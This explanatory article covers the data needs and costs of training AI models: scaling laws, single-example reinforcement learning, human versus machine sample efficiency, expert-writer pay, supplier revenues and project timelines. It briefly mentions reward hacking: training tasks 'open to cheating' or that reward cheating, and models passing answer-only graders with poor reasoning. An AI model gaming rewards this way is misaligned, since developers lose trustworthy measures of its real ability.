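In their 2022 paper on the language model Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated β at 0.28 for the part of the loss above the floor. Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the results in 2024 and got 0.37. With these estimates, halving the part of the loss above the floor would take 7 to 12 times as much text.

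Learning curves for images and speech also have flat stretches. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the ImageNet networks that Hestness and colleagues trained did no better than guessing. Curves can flatten again on large datasets, because wrong labels and ambiguous cases cause errors that more data can't remove, or because the network is too small to learn more. A speech network with 1.7 million weights stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours.

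Gulshan and colleagues had doctors grade 128,175 retinal photographs. They also trained their network on smaller samples and found that accuracy levelled off near 60,000 photographs, so more of the same kind would have added little for that network and those labels. That number isn't a general requirement for reading retinas. The 2017 version of the network was trained on many more photographs and did better, although the larger training set wasn't the only change.

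### Rare cases

A learning curve plots performance against the total number of examples, but a program learns what cancer looks like mainly from scans that show it. If 0.5% of women in a screening programme have cancer, a developer needs about 200,000 scans to get 1,000 that show it. Adding positive cases from hospital records, as the Google team did with abnormal retinas, saves labelling work, but somebody must already have found those patients among many healthy ones.

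Testing also needs rare cases. Suppose a system detects all 300 cancers in a test. If it really misses a fraction p of cancers, the chance of seeing no misses in n cases is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The test therefore gives only an upper limit, with 95% confidence:

miss rate < 3 / n (approximately)

A model that finds all 300 cancers in a test set could still have a true miss rate of nearly 1%. If 0.5% of scans show cancer, a random sample needs about 60,000 scans to include 300 cancers, and lowering the possible miss rate to 0.1% would take 600,000. The Indian audit of Google's retinal system covered 4,537 photographs, but the results imply that only about 130 showed severe or proliferative disease, since the system missed four such cases and detected 97.0%. The system's true miss rate for these cases could be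 roughly 1% to 8%.

Unusual forms of the disease are rarer still. Suppose one retinal photograph in 20,000 shows a particular form of bleeding. A random set of 60,000 photographs would contain three such photographs on average and would have about a 5% chance of containing none. Doubling the set would add only about three more. Adding 100 such photographs from eye hospitals would enlarge the set by less than 0.2% and give the model far more to learn from. The developer wouldn't notice the gap from the overall error rate, because failing on all of these cases would raise it by only 0.005 percentage points.

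Hutter suggests that this may partly explain why learning curves flatten. In his simplified model, a learner only memorises the kinds of case it has seen and errs on the others. The common kinds soon appear in the training set, so further improvement depends on rarer ones. The resulting curve can have any exponent. Real networks do more than memorise, but the model shows why coverage can matter more than the total number of examples. The formula assumes that new examples come at random from the same source, so a developer who deliberately collects missing kinds of case can do better than it predicts.

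### Starting from a pretrained model

Hestness and colleagues measured their curves on models that started from random weights. Most developers now start with a pretrained model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Even in 2016, Google's retinal network started from weights trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much data this saves. They trained networks at OpenAI to predict Python code, starting some from random weights and others from weights pretrained on ordinary text. For each pretrained network, they calculated how much extra Python a network of the same size would have needed to do equally well from scratch. When Python was scarce, the results fitted this formula:

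D_T = 19,000 · D_F^0.18 · N^0.38

D_T is the amount of extra Python, in characters, that pretraining was worth, D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, and N is the number of weights.

One network had 40 million weights and was fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python. Judging by its own curve, pretraining was worth about 1,000 times that much data. The formula, which averages over many networks, gives about 475 times. With ten times as much Python, the formula gives only 72 times, so pretraining helps most where examples are scarcest. Pretraining harmed the smallest networks once Python was plentiful, apparently because the pretrained weights were hard to change.

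The choice of pretraining data also mattered. Replacing half the text with code in other programming languages would make pretraining nearly four times as valuable for the same small network. But Hernandez and colleagues found that Python was still much better than other languages as training data for predicting Python. They tested only Python prediction, without labels or RL, so their multipliers may not hold for reading mammograms or contracts.

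*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a different formula, which makes the remaining need for examples easier to see:

loss = (G + A · p^(−α)) · f^(−β) + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining data and f is the amount of fine-tuning data. More pretraining shrinks the term with p but not G, the gap between what a model can learn from pretraining and what it needs for the new domain. If G is large, only examples from the domain will reduce the loss much further.

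Fine-tuning a large language model can take as few as 1,000 examples. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues built LIMA by fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen requests and answers. People comparing its replies with GPT-4's judged them equal or better 43% of the time. In 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues built s1 by fine-tuning a Qwen model from Alibaba on 1,000 difficult questions with worked reasoning, which greatly improved its results in competition mathematics. They had selected these questions from a pool of about 59,000, and training on the whole pool did little better. The final count of 1,000 understates the work involved, because it excludes both this selection and the use of a stronger model to write the reasoning.

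### Training on a single example

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used RL to train a small Qwen model specialised in mathematics on a single geometry problem. Its score on MATH500, a benchmark of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, matching the result of training on 1,209 problems.

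Training on a different single problem, finding the wind speed that puts a certain pressure on a sail, worked about as well. The stored answer is 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate. Before any training, the model could usually do every step except the last, a cube root, and it gave 12.7 in 57.8% of attempts. Wang and colleagues had it attempt the problem 1,024 times per training step for well over 1,000 steps, which is more than a million attempts. By the end, its reasoning about the sail had turned into multilingual gibberish containing a correct calculation, but it still answered the test questions normally.

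Wang and colleagues found that a large part of the gain, both with one example and with the full set, came from fixing faults in how the model presented its answers. On one test question, for example, the untrained model had printed the word "Highlight" over and over without giving an answer.

A test with a false answer supports this. When the researchers changed the sail problem's stored answer to 929725, which the model never produced, the model's score still rose to 64.4%, compared with 74.8% with the original answer in the same setup. Nearly three quarters of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the model getting the answer right. It seems to have come from a part of the training formula that encourages varied output, since that part alone raised the score to 63.4%. Correct feedback added about ten more points, which is a useful gain from one problem.

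*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem can also improve results in physics, chemistry and biology. The effect can disappear on other kinds of problem. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the single-example experiment with a general Qwen model and Meta's Llama. Besides mathematics, they used Operation (puzzles with newly defined mathematical operations) and SynLogic (varied logic puzzles).

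| Model and test | Before RL | One selected example | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8% | 65.2% | 71.0% |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2% | 69.2% | 82.4% |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5% | 0.8% | 42.6% |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5% | 30.3% | 38.6% |

One example was nearly enough when the model could already find correct answers given many attempts. A single example didn't help on SynLogic or with Llama on mathematics, although the full set still did. The models never solved the selected logic puzzle, so they learned nothing from their attempts. Two easier puzzles worked better. Both models soon learned to solve them and improved at other puzzles of the same type, but not at different types.

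Qwen's pretraining data may also have included some of the test questions. Given the first 80% of a MATH500 problem, Qwen reproduced the rest word for word 40.2% of the time. But it never did this on Operation, where a single example also worked, so memorised questions can't be the whole explanation.

### Teaching a skill or drawing it out

These experiments suggest that a few examples mostly draw out abilities from pretraining. A pretrained model may, for example, have learned how to solve an equation but not reliably finish the solution. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea more directly in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. RL with a full training set had raised a small Qwen model's single-attempt success rate from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition. The researchers then had the original model write the solutions, but wherever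 the RL-trained model preferred a different next token (a word or fragment of a word), they used that token instead.

This replaced only about 4% of tokens but raised success to 18.4%, achieving 90.5% of the gain from RL. Just making the original model begin with "Alright", as the RL-trained model always did in the mixed solutions, brought success to 13.2%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the mixture solved 67.5% of problems at least once, compared with 61.4% for the RL-trained model.

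The original model could evidently write most of a good solution itself, but it couldn't reliably make the right choices at the critical points. Using its own preferred tokens there raised success only to 14.7%. A few replacements can also have large effects, because each one affects everything that follows. The mixed solutions were nearly twice as long as the original model's.

Others argue that RL builds new abilities. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes 13 patterns of internal activity that were close to zero early in RL and clearly present by the end. This suggests new abilities, but the patterns could still draw on knowledge already in the weights. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL makes a model better at small steps it can already perform, until it can complete chains of reasoning that it previously could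 not.

Arithmetic shows how this could happen. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time will complete all ten in about 0.1% of attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 90%, it will complete all ten 35% of the time. The model could already do each step some of the time, but someone who watched 100 attempts before training and 100 after would probably conclude that it had learned a new skill.

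SynLogic is the best evidence here that training can do more than bring out a model's latent skills. Training on the full set raised Qwen's score from 1.5% to 42.6%, while rewarding it only for correct formatting left it at 1.5%. So a few examples can be enough to bring out a skill the model nearly has, but an unfamiliar skill still seems to need a large and varied set.

### How little a pass or fail reveals

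A pass or fail can carry at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information per result is:

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂ (1 − p)

At a success rate of 50% this is one bit, at 2% it is 0.14 bits, and at 0.1% it is about 0.01 bits.

By comparison, an ImageNet label supplies about 10 bits per picture. In the AIME experiment, the RL-trained model's solutions averaged 6,504 tokens, and a grader would mark each one simply pass or fail. An expert's worked solution of the same length gives the model a suitable next token at every point. If each token carried only one bit of new information, the solution would supply about 6,500 bits, though many of them would concern wording rather than mathematics.

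One example can draw out a skill that a model already has but can seldom teach a new one, partly because the two require different amounts of information. Choosing among 1,000 existing habits takes only about 10 bits. Learning the rules of an unfamiliar kind of puzzle probably takes far more, and a model that almost never succeeds gets hardly any information from each attempt. RL is still practical because a computer can make and grade thousands of attempts.

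The result can also be misleading. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found training problems on which models often reached the right answer through poor reasoning. A grader that checks only the final answer passes these attempts. On many such problems, the reasoning stayed poor throughout training.

### Comparing people with machines

People often learn from far fewer examples than AI systems do. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) compares the two by sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to become competent. The video version, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, gives the full calculation. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in some 200 million by adulthood. The leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is at least 50,000 times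 as much and perhaps a million times. Patel adds that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice.

Estimates of how many words humans learn from vary, but not enough to matter here. *AI Learning Efficiency* uses deliberately high assumptions to get 105 million words by age four, and suggests the real number is 10 to 100 times lower. The harder question is whether words are the right thing to count.

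Patel rejects the objection that evolution gave people their own form of pretraining, because the human genome is far too small to store the equivalent of a trained model's weights. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, but at two bits per DNA letter it is under one gigabyte, which strengthens his point. He thinks evolution more likely supplied good learning rules and goals. That would explain why people need fewer examples than models do, but developers would still have to discover those rules before models could learn as efficiently.

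Another objection is that children also see, hear and touch the world. Patel estimates that counting these senses would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. A post on the forum LessWrong, *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, argues that the total could match or exceed the training data of a leading language model. But Patel and Steven Byrnes, a researcher who commented on the post, both point out that people born blind miss most of this information and still develop normal general intelligence. This suggests that the amount of sensory data can't explain much of human ability, although touch and movement may still provide information that text doesn't.

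A third possibility is that the brain learns efficiently because it is so large. Patel compares its roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, with about 5 trillion weights in a leading model. He then uses the Chinchilla formula to estimate how much data a larger model could save:

loss = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the floor. When a developer divides a fixed computing budget between N and D as well as possible, the term with N is 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the term with D. An infinitely large model would remove the term with N altogether. The term with D could then be 1.82 times as large for the same loss, so the model would need less data by a factor of:

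1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Besiroglu and colleagues' version of the formula gives about 7, so Patel's figure of about 10 is still reasonable. The constants A and B make no difference. Growing a model from 5 trillion weights to 100 trillion would save even less, a factor of about 4.5.

The calculation has several weaknesses. It assumes the best division of the budget between model size and data, but developers often train smaller models on extra data because they are cheaper to run. If a model is eight times smaller than the ideal and trained on eight times the data, an infinitely large model could match it with about 140 times less data. Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted their formula to models much smaller than a brain, so it may not hold at that size. Finally, the calculation compares models by how well they predict text, which people do poorly, so equal loss doesn't mean equal ability. These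 points make the factor of 10 less certain, but they don't show that size alone could close a gap of many thousands.

The LessWrong post puts more weight on prior knowledge. It cites Dubey and colleagues (2018), who disguised the ladders, monsters and other familiar objects in a simple video game and asked people to play it. The time needed to finish rose from under two minutes to more than 20. Prior knowledge also helps language models, which can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once. By that standard, a pretrained model learns quickly, and it is unfair to compare its entire training with a person's few hours of practice.

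Patel answers that the gap persists even after pretraining. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, whereas a model often needs large numbers of expert examples to gain a new skill. The two sides are partly describing different kinds of learning. A model normally keeps what it picks up from documentation only while the text is in its context, and changing its weights so that the skill lasts usually takes much more training.

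Byrnes proposes a fairer test for driving, in which a general learning program gets the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, and then 30 hours of practice in a real car. He argues that no existing method would produce a competent driver, because somebody would already have used one that could. The post's writer agrees that some ideas are missing but suspects that the computers in cars are also too small. He gives about a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing method could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving.

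## What the data costs in money and time

A laboratory that needs 2,000 new tasks has to pay for more than 2,000 drafts, because some turn out to be wrong, too easy or open to cheating. The cost that matters is therefore the cost of an example that passes the checks:

cost per accepted example = (acquisition + labour + verification) / share accepted

Acquisition is the price of the raw material, such as a hospital's fee for extracting scans. Labour is the time people spend writing or labelling, and verification is the time others spend checking.

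Suppose an accountant takes four hours to write a task, and two colleagues each take an hour to review it. All three earn $110 an hour and the raw material is free, so each draft costs $660. If 60% of drafts pass, each accepted task costs $660 / 0.6, or $1,100, including $440 for drafts that the laboratory throws away.

If only 30% of drafts passed, an accepted task would cost $2,200, the same as if everyone's pay had doubled. Catching bad drafts sooner would save less, because most of the money goes to writing. If the first reviewer caught every bad draft and the second saw only the good ones, an accepted task would still cost about $1,030.

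Labelling an existing record is far cheaper. The doctors on Google's retinal project made about 528,000 gradings. If each grading took one minute, at $110 an hour, the total would be about $970,000, or $7.55 for each of the 128,175 photographs. Rare conditions raise the cost, as rejected drafts do. If one record in 200 shows the disease, as in breast screening, a cost of $7.55 per record means $1,510 per positive case.

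### What experts earn

The $110 in the example is close to current pay for experts. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI laboratories, says they earn $111 an hour on average, according to the Swedish business site Dagens PS. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, has put the average at about $125. AI trainers overall average $31 an hour, and simple jobs pay $12 to $25.

Some specialists can get much more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report from October that recruiters were offering a civil rights attorney $400 an hour. For each hourly rate, the table assumes four hours of writing, two hours of review and a 60% pass rate.

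| Worker | Pay per hour | Cost per accepted task |
|---|---|---|
| Average AI trainer | $31 | $310 |
| Lawyer, Mercor's usual range | $60–150 | $600–1,500 |
| Finance specialist | $60–180 | $600–1,800 |
| Software engineer | Up to $120 | Up to $1,200 |
| Doctor | $110–250 | $1,100–2,500 |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | $1,700 |
| Civil rights attorney | $400 | $4,000 |

A doctor who works through Mercor said the hourly pay matched his medical salary. But most of the rates in the table come from advertisements, and some workers receive far less. Dagens PS mentions a company that promised Swedish-speaking labellers at least €26 an hour, while workers on LinkedIn described pay as low as €3. Others complained of unpaid tests and interviews that led to no work.

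### What laboratories pay

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000. A few very complex software tasks might sell for $20,000. The $1,100 task falls within the usual range, but the $1,100 covers only the experts' pay. A supplier that passes two thirds of its revenue to experts, as Mercor does, would have to charge $1,650 for it.

A task sold for $200, the bottom of the range, would leave such a supplier $133 for pay, enough for little more than an hour of an expert's time at $110 an hour. The cheapest tasks must therefore be quick to write, be written by lower-paid workers or be sold to several buyers. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones, which suggests that suppliers expect to sell a non-exclusive task to four or five laboratories. If five buyers split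 the cost of the $1,650 task, each would pay $330.

Environments are a separate expense. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $20,000 for a copy of a website, and one interviewee estimated around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complicated product such as the messaging program Slack. Spread over 200 tasks, that is $100 or $1,500 per task. A realistic environment can therefore cost more than the experts' work unless the developer reuses it many times.

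One researcher had seen contracts worth $300,000 to $500,000, and a founder said contracts often reach seven figures per quarter. Mercor has published an example of what a project of this size might achieve. Its specialists prepared 1,928 tasks to train a large Qwen model, and the model's success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026).

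At Barber and Denain's prices, the 1,928 tasks would sell for between about $390,000 and $3.9 million. If each task cost $1,100 in experts' time, the total would be $2.1 million, or about $190,000 per percentage point gained. Mercor sells this kind of work and reported the result itself, so the improvement needs an independent check.

### How much suppliers earn

Suppliers often announce gross revenue, which counts everything their customers pay. Net revenue leaves out the money that goes straight to the experts. Many of the figures are also annualised, meaning the company has multiplied a recent month's sales by 12, so a fast-growing supplier may never have earned that much in a year.

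Mercor raised $750 million on 10 November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round*. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* quotes Foody's claim that gross annualised revenue had reached $3 billion, based on $250 million of sales in the latest month. If two thirds of that still goes to experts, Mercor keeps about $1 billion a year.

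The Chinese technology writer 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, relays a report by The Information on a financial document with firmer figures for the first half of 2026. Mercor's revenue in those six months was $614 million, more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models. Mercor paid roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors. Dagens PS gives a roughly consistent figure, reporting that Mercor claims to pay out more than $4 million a day, which would be about 72% of its sales in June, when annualised revenue was $2 billion.

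Suppliers have expenses besides experts. Foody says Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026).

| Supplier | Latest reported revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $3 billion, annualised | Chief executive's statement; gross |
| Handshake | Over $1 billion, annualised | Press report; gross |
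| Surge AI | Over $1 billion | Press report; gross or net unclear |
| Micro1 | $500 million, annualised | Unnamed source; gross |
| Snorkel AI | Over $350 million, annualised | Company statement; sells finished data |

The figures for Handshake and Micro1 come from Inc. Russia, which relays a TechCrunch report. It puts Micro1's net revenue at $150 million to $200 million and describes the company as keeping 60% to 70% of its gross revenue, but the net figure makes sense only if Micro1 pays out that share. Micro1 earns a gross margin of 80% to 90% on ready-made data that it can sell to several customers.

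Snorkel charges for finished datasets and environments rather than for experts' hours, so its revenue isn't directly comparable with Mercor's. Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand* reports that Snorkel's annualised revenue was only about $20 million a year earlier.

At these rates, the five suppliers together take in nearly $6 billion a year. *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, Gold's February report for CNN, cites an estimate by an analyst at the research firm PitchBook that the industry is worth at least $17 billion. The table omits many firms, including Scale AI, which may explain some of the difference, but the $17 billion may also measure something other than annual sales, such as the value of the companies.

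### Data against compute

People disagree about whether data or compute, the use of computer chips to train and run models, costs more. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimated the 2024 revenues of major labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox. The total was about 3.1 times the compute cost of the final training runs of leading models released that year, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B.

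The comparison measures spending on data more broadly than spending on compute. The suppliers' revenues include work for every customer and purpose, while Zhu and Kang state that they count only final training runs, which leaves out earlier experiments, failed attempts and research on other models. If laboratories spent more than 3.1 times as much on all their research compute as on those final runs, compute was the larger expense.

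Zhu and Kang also estimate that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while compute costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute most of the labelling increase to Mercor, which had started from almost nothing, and don't expect such growth to continue.

In two case studies, the estimated cost of data far exceeds the cost of compute. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, cost $360 in compute to train. Zhu and Kang estimate that its 600 annotations cost about $60,000, or $100 each. They apply the same price to the 140,000 training samples for MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model, and get $14 million, compared with $500,000 for compute. MiniMax may not have paid anything like this, because some of its samples may have come from other models. But even if $100 is ten times too high, data would still cost about 17 times as much as compute for SkyRL-SQL and about three times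 as much for MiniMax-M1. A small team that adapts an existing model can therefore easily spend most of its money on data.

A leading laboratory, by contrast, appears to spend far less on RL environments than on compute. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, and compare this with OpenAI's projected research compute of about $19 billion in 2026. The comparison mixes one company's plan with a projection for another, but a later estimate for Anthropic alone supports the same conclusion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic used at least $5.93 billion of compute on training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026. At that rate, $1 billion a year for environments would equal about 8% of Anthropic's spending on this compute.

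Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025 on compute and infrastructure. The remaining $5.32 billion also covered salaries and other expenses, so Anthropic spent less on data than on compute and infrastructure.

The difference seems even larger at OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* says training could cost up to $19 billion in 2026. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* gives a forecast of $500 million a year for acquiring training data, falling to $200 million late in the decade. At $19 billion for training, $500 million for data would be under 3% of that amount. The data forecast may predate the current demand for expert-written tasks, though, and could omit some spending on them.

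Spending on data isn't obviously shrinking relative to spending on compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including the cost of serving customers. Mercor's annualised sales tripled between February and November, about the same pace as Anthropic's compute spending. But at an annual rate, Anthropic's spending is more than six times the combined annualised revenue of all five suppliers in the table.

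Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, ask what pretraining text would cost if developers had to pay people to write it. They assume that someone types 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries:

$3.85 / (30 × 60) ≈ $0.0021 per word

A trillion words would then cost about $2.1 billion. For all 64 models studied, released between 2016 and 2024, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as training, and for GPT-4 it would have cost 300 times as much. These estimates are deliberately low. By the same method, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, but its 15th edition cost $32 million to produce, excluding printing.

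Kandpal and Raffel use this replacement cost to argue that developers should compensate writers, most of whom have received nothing. Their estimate is useful for judging how much human work a model depends on, but adding up the estimates for different models would count the same web pages many times.

| Source | What counts as data | What counts as compute or training | Data compared with the other cost |
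|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Kang | Labelling companies' revenue in 2024 | Final runs of leading models | 3.1 times |
| Barber and Denain | Anthropic's possible yearly spending on RL environments | OpenAI's projected research compute for 2026 | About 5% |
| Kandpal and Raffel | Cost of rewriting the pretraining text | Hardware and energy for each model, and staff in some cases | At least 10 times |

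These results are compatible. Barber and Denain's comparison is the most useful for understanding a laboratory's actual budget, and it suggests that the largest companies could afford far more data than they buy.

### Mechanize's case for expensive tasks

The start-up Mechanize argues that laboratories should pay more for each task because compute is so expensive. It builds RL tasks, so it would profit if they did. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, start from the $15 that customers then paid for a million tokens of output from xAI's model Grok 4. They expected a typical attempt at a task to reach about 500,000 tokens within a year, five times the length they were seeing. With 64 attempts per task, one training run costs:

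500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

Erdil and colleagues assume that a laboratory uses each task in five runs, which brings the compute cost over the task's lifetime to $2,400. With attempts as long as they were in August 2025, the total is about $480. They argue that it makes little sense to spend $2,400 on compute for a $100 task, because a bad task wastes the compute as well.

Suppose 40% of $200 tasks are useful, compared with 80% of $2,000 tasks. If each task uses $2,400 of compute, the total cost per useful task is:

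Cheap tasks: ($200 + $2,400) / 0.4 = $6,500

Expensive tasks: ($2,000 + $2,400) / 0.8 = $5,500

The expensive tasks are the better buy here, but if compute were only $480 per task, the cheap ones would be, at $1,700 against $3,100. With these prices and shares, the expensive tasks become the better buy once compute exceeds $1,600 per task.

Mechanize's argument is weaker if the laboratory can recognise bad tasks early. If it drops them after the first $480 run, the total cost per useful task is about $3,620 for cheap tasks and about $5,020 for expensive ones. A task that nobody ever solves is easy to notice, but one that rewards cheating may look like a good task through all five runs, so the argument is strongest for flaws that developers are slow to find.

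The $2,400 may also be too high, because it uses the price charged to customers. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after paying to serve customers. At that margin, compute that customers would buy for $2,400 costs the laboratory about $360. Erdil and colleagues use the higher figure because a laboratory can't sell compute while using it for training. That is reasonable for a company like Anthropic, which says demand exceeds its available compute, but a figure closer to $360 makes more sense for a laboratory with idle chips.

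Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year, by roughly August 2026, laboratories would be paying a few thousand dollars per task to train their flagship models. Barber and Denain collected their range of $200 to $2,000 before that date, so it can't settle whether the forecast was right. Later wages make the forecast look plausible for specialist tasks. A doctor at $250 an hour would bring the cost of an accepted task to $2,500, and a supplier keeping a third of its revenue would charge $3,750. But many tasks come from cheaper workers, and the suppliers' rapid growth could reflect more tasks rather than more expensive ones, so the forecast remains unproven for the average task.

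### How long a dataset takes

A simple model of time has three parts:

duration = set-up + the longer of outcome delay and production time

Set-up covers contracts, permissions, the labelling guide and the environment. The outcome delay is the wait for a result, such as two years of follow-up after a mammogram. Production time is how long people need to write, label and check the examples, and it can overlap with the outcome delay.

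For example, 2,000 accepted tasks at a 60% pass rate require about 3,300 drafts. At six hours per draft, that is about 20,000 hours of work. Fifty experts working 20 hours a week would take 20 weeks, and 200 experts would take five. Total pay is $2.2 million for either group if they earn the same wage and work equally well. The table compares this project with a mammogram dataset, using invented set-up and production times.

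| Project | Set-up | Outcome delay | Production | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks, 50 experts | 8 weeks | None | 20 weeks | 28 weeks |
| Office tasks, 200 experts | 8 weeks | None | 5 weeks | 13 weeks |
| New mammograms, 10 readers | 26 weeks | 104 weeks | 20 weeks | 130 weeks |
| New mammograms, 40 readers | 26 weeks | 104 weeks | 5 weeks | 130 weeks |
| Old mammograms with known outcomes, 40 readers | 26 weeks | None | 5 weeks | 31 weeks |

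Hiring four times as many people more than halves the time for the office tasks but saves no time on the new mammograms. Old records remove the wait because the two years have already passed, but they come from older machines and from the patients doctors chose to test. The mammogram rows understate the time for new scans, since the two years begin only when a woman comes for screening. If the hospital needs a year to collect enough scans, the last result arrives a year later than the table shows. Paying to bring in more hospitals can shorten that year, but not the two-year follow-up.

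Buying a ready-made dataset cuts production time, just as using old records cuts the wait for outcomes. Forbes reported, according to EconoTimes, that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American labelling companies. The figure came from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Forbes also reported that ready-made data may save Chinese laboratories time in testing ways to train their models. A laboratory that wants exclusive data usually has to wait while someone makes it.

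### Why more money doesn't always mean more speed

Foody says laboratories want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply, even though more than 100,000 people have joined its network. He sells this work, so he has reason to stress the demand for it. By contrast, one founder cited by Barber and Denain thought managing experts was harder than finding them.

Mercor's accounts fit the founder's view somewhat better. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as experts' pay, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. If experts in general were the main shortage, their pay should have taken a growing share of revenue. But the margin might also have risen because Mercor sold different products, and there could be severe shortages in small fields that don't show up in an average, as the $400 an hour for one kind of attorney suggests.

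Poor management can cancel much of the benefit of a larger workforce. Suppose the office-task project grows from 50 experts to 200, and hurried training lowers the share of accepted drafts from 60% to 40%. The work still finishes sooner than it would with 50 people, but it takes seven and a half weeks instead of the five it would have taken at 60%. The experts' pay for the same number of accepted tasks rises by 50%, from $2.2 million to $3.3 million. If the reviewers are also new and let bad tasks through, the project may appear to be on schedule and still produce a worse dataset.

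Tasks also take longer to write as models improve. Dagens PS describes how the mathematician Bogdan Grechuk writes problems for Surge AI that he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then sees the latest ChatGPT answer them in half an hour. When this happens, hours of expert work may produce nothing useful for training, and the next problem has to be harder.

For some kinds of work, experts can't agree on what counts as good. Foody told Gold that Mercor had hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon*, a student humour magazine, to write jokes and rubrics for a model. But people find different things funny, and he concluded that the project needed experts who understood humour in different places. Each additional group of experts would need its own rubrics and reviewers, which would add time and money to both set-up and production.

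Getting permission can take longer than the work itself. A hospital has to approve the use of its records, and a software company may have to let an agent operate its product. Barber and Denain mention partnerships such as Anthropic's with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI's with the shopping platform Shopify, and think such companies likely help create environments or tasks. Other companies refuse access. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocks most AI agents from its website. A laboratory can sometimes build a replica of a website or product instead, but it can't replicate a hospital's records, and hiring more annotators won't speed up the hospital's decision.

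Security failures can stop a project after production has begun. In March 2026 Mercor suffered a supply-chain attack, a breach through software or services that a company buys from others. Meta paused its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by late July, according to Wired reporting relayed by 茄子. A project that depended entirely on Mercor would have lost at least four months, nearly as long as the 20 weeks of production in the office-task example.

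Mercor's total sales kept growing after the attack, so the damage to one customer's schedule didn't stop the wider trade. A laboratory can reduce this risk by moving the work in-house, which Barber and Denain say has become more common. It then keeps its training plans private and avoids the supplier's margin, about $550 on a task that costs $1,650, but it has to recruit and manage the experts itself.

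## Why some domains had data before others

A laboratory pays $1,000 or more for a task about company accounts because an expert has to write it. The first coding models could learn without such purchases because programmers had already published millions of programs for their own reasons. How early a domain has data therefore depends partly on whether people have already produced examples for other purposes, how many exist, what verifies them and how long verification takes.

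The table answers these four questions for nine domains. The times are for verifying one new example.

| Domain | Who paid for the examples | What verifies them | How long that takes | How many exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Employers and volunteer programmers | Tests | Seconds to minutes | 28 million public repositories |
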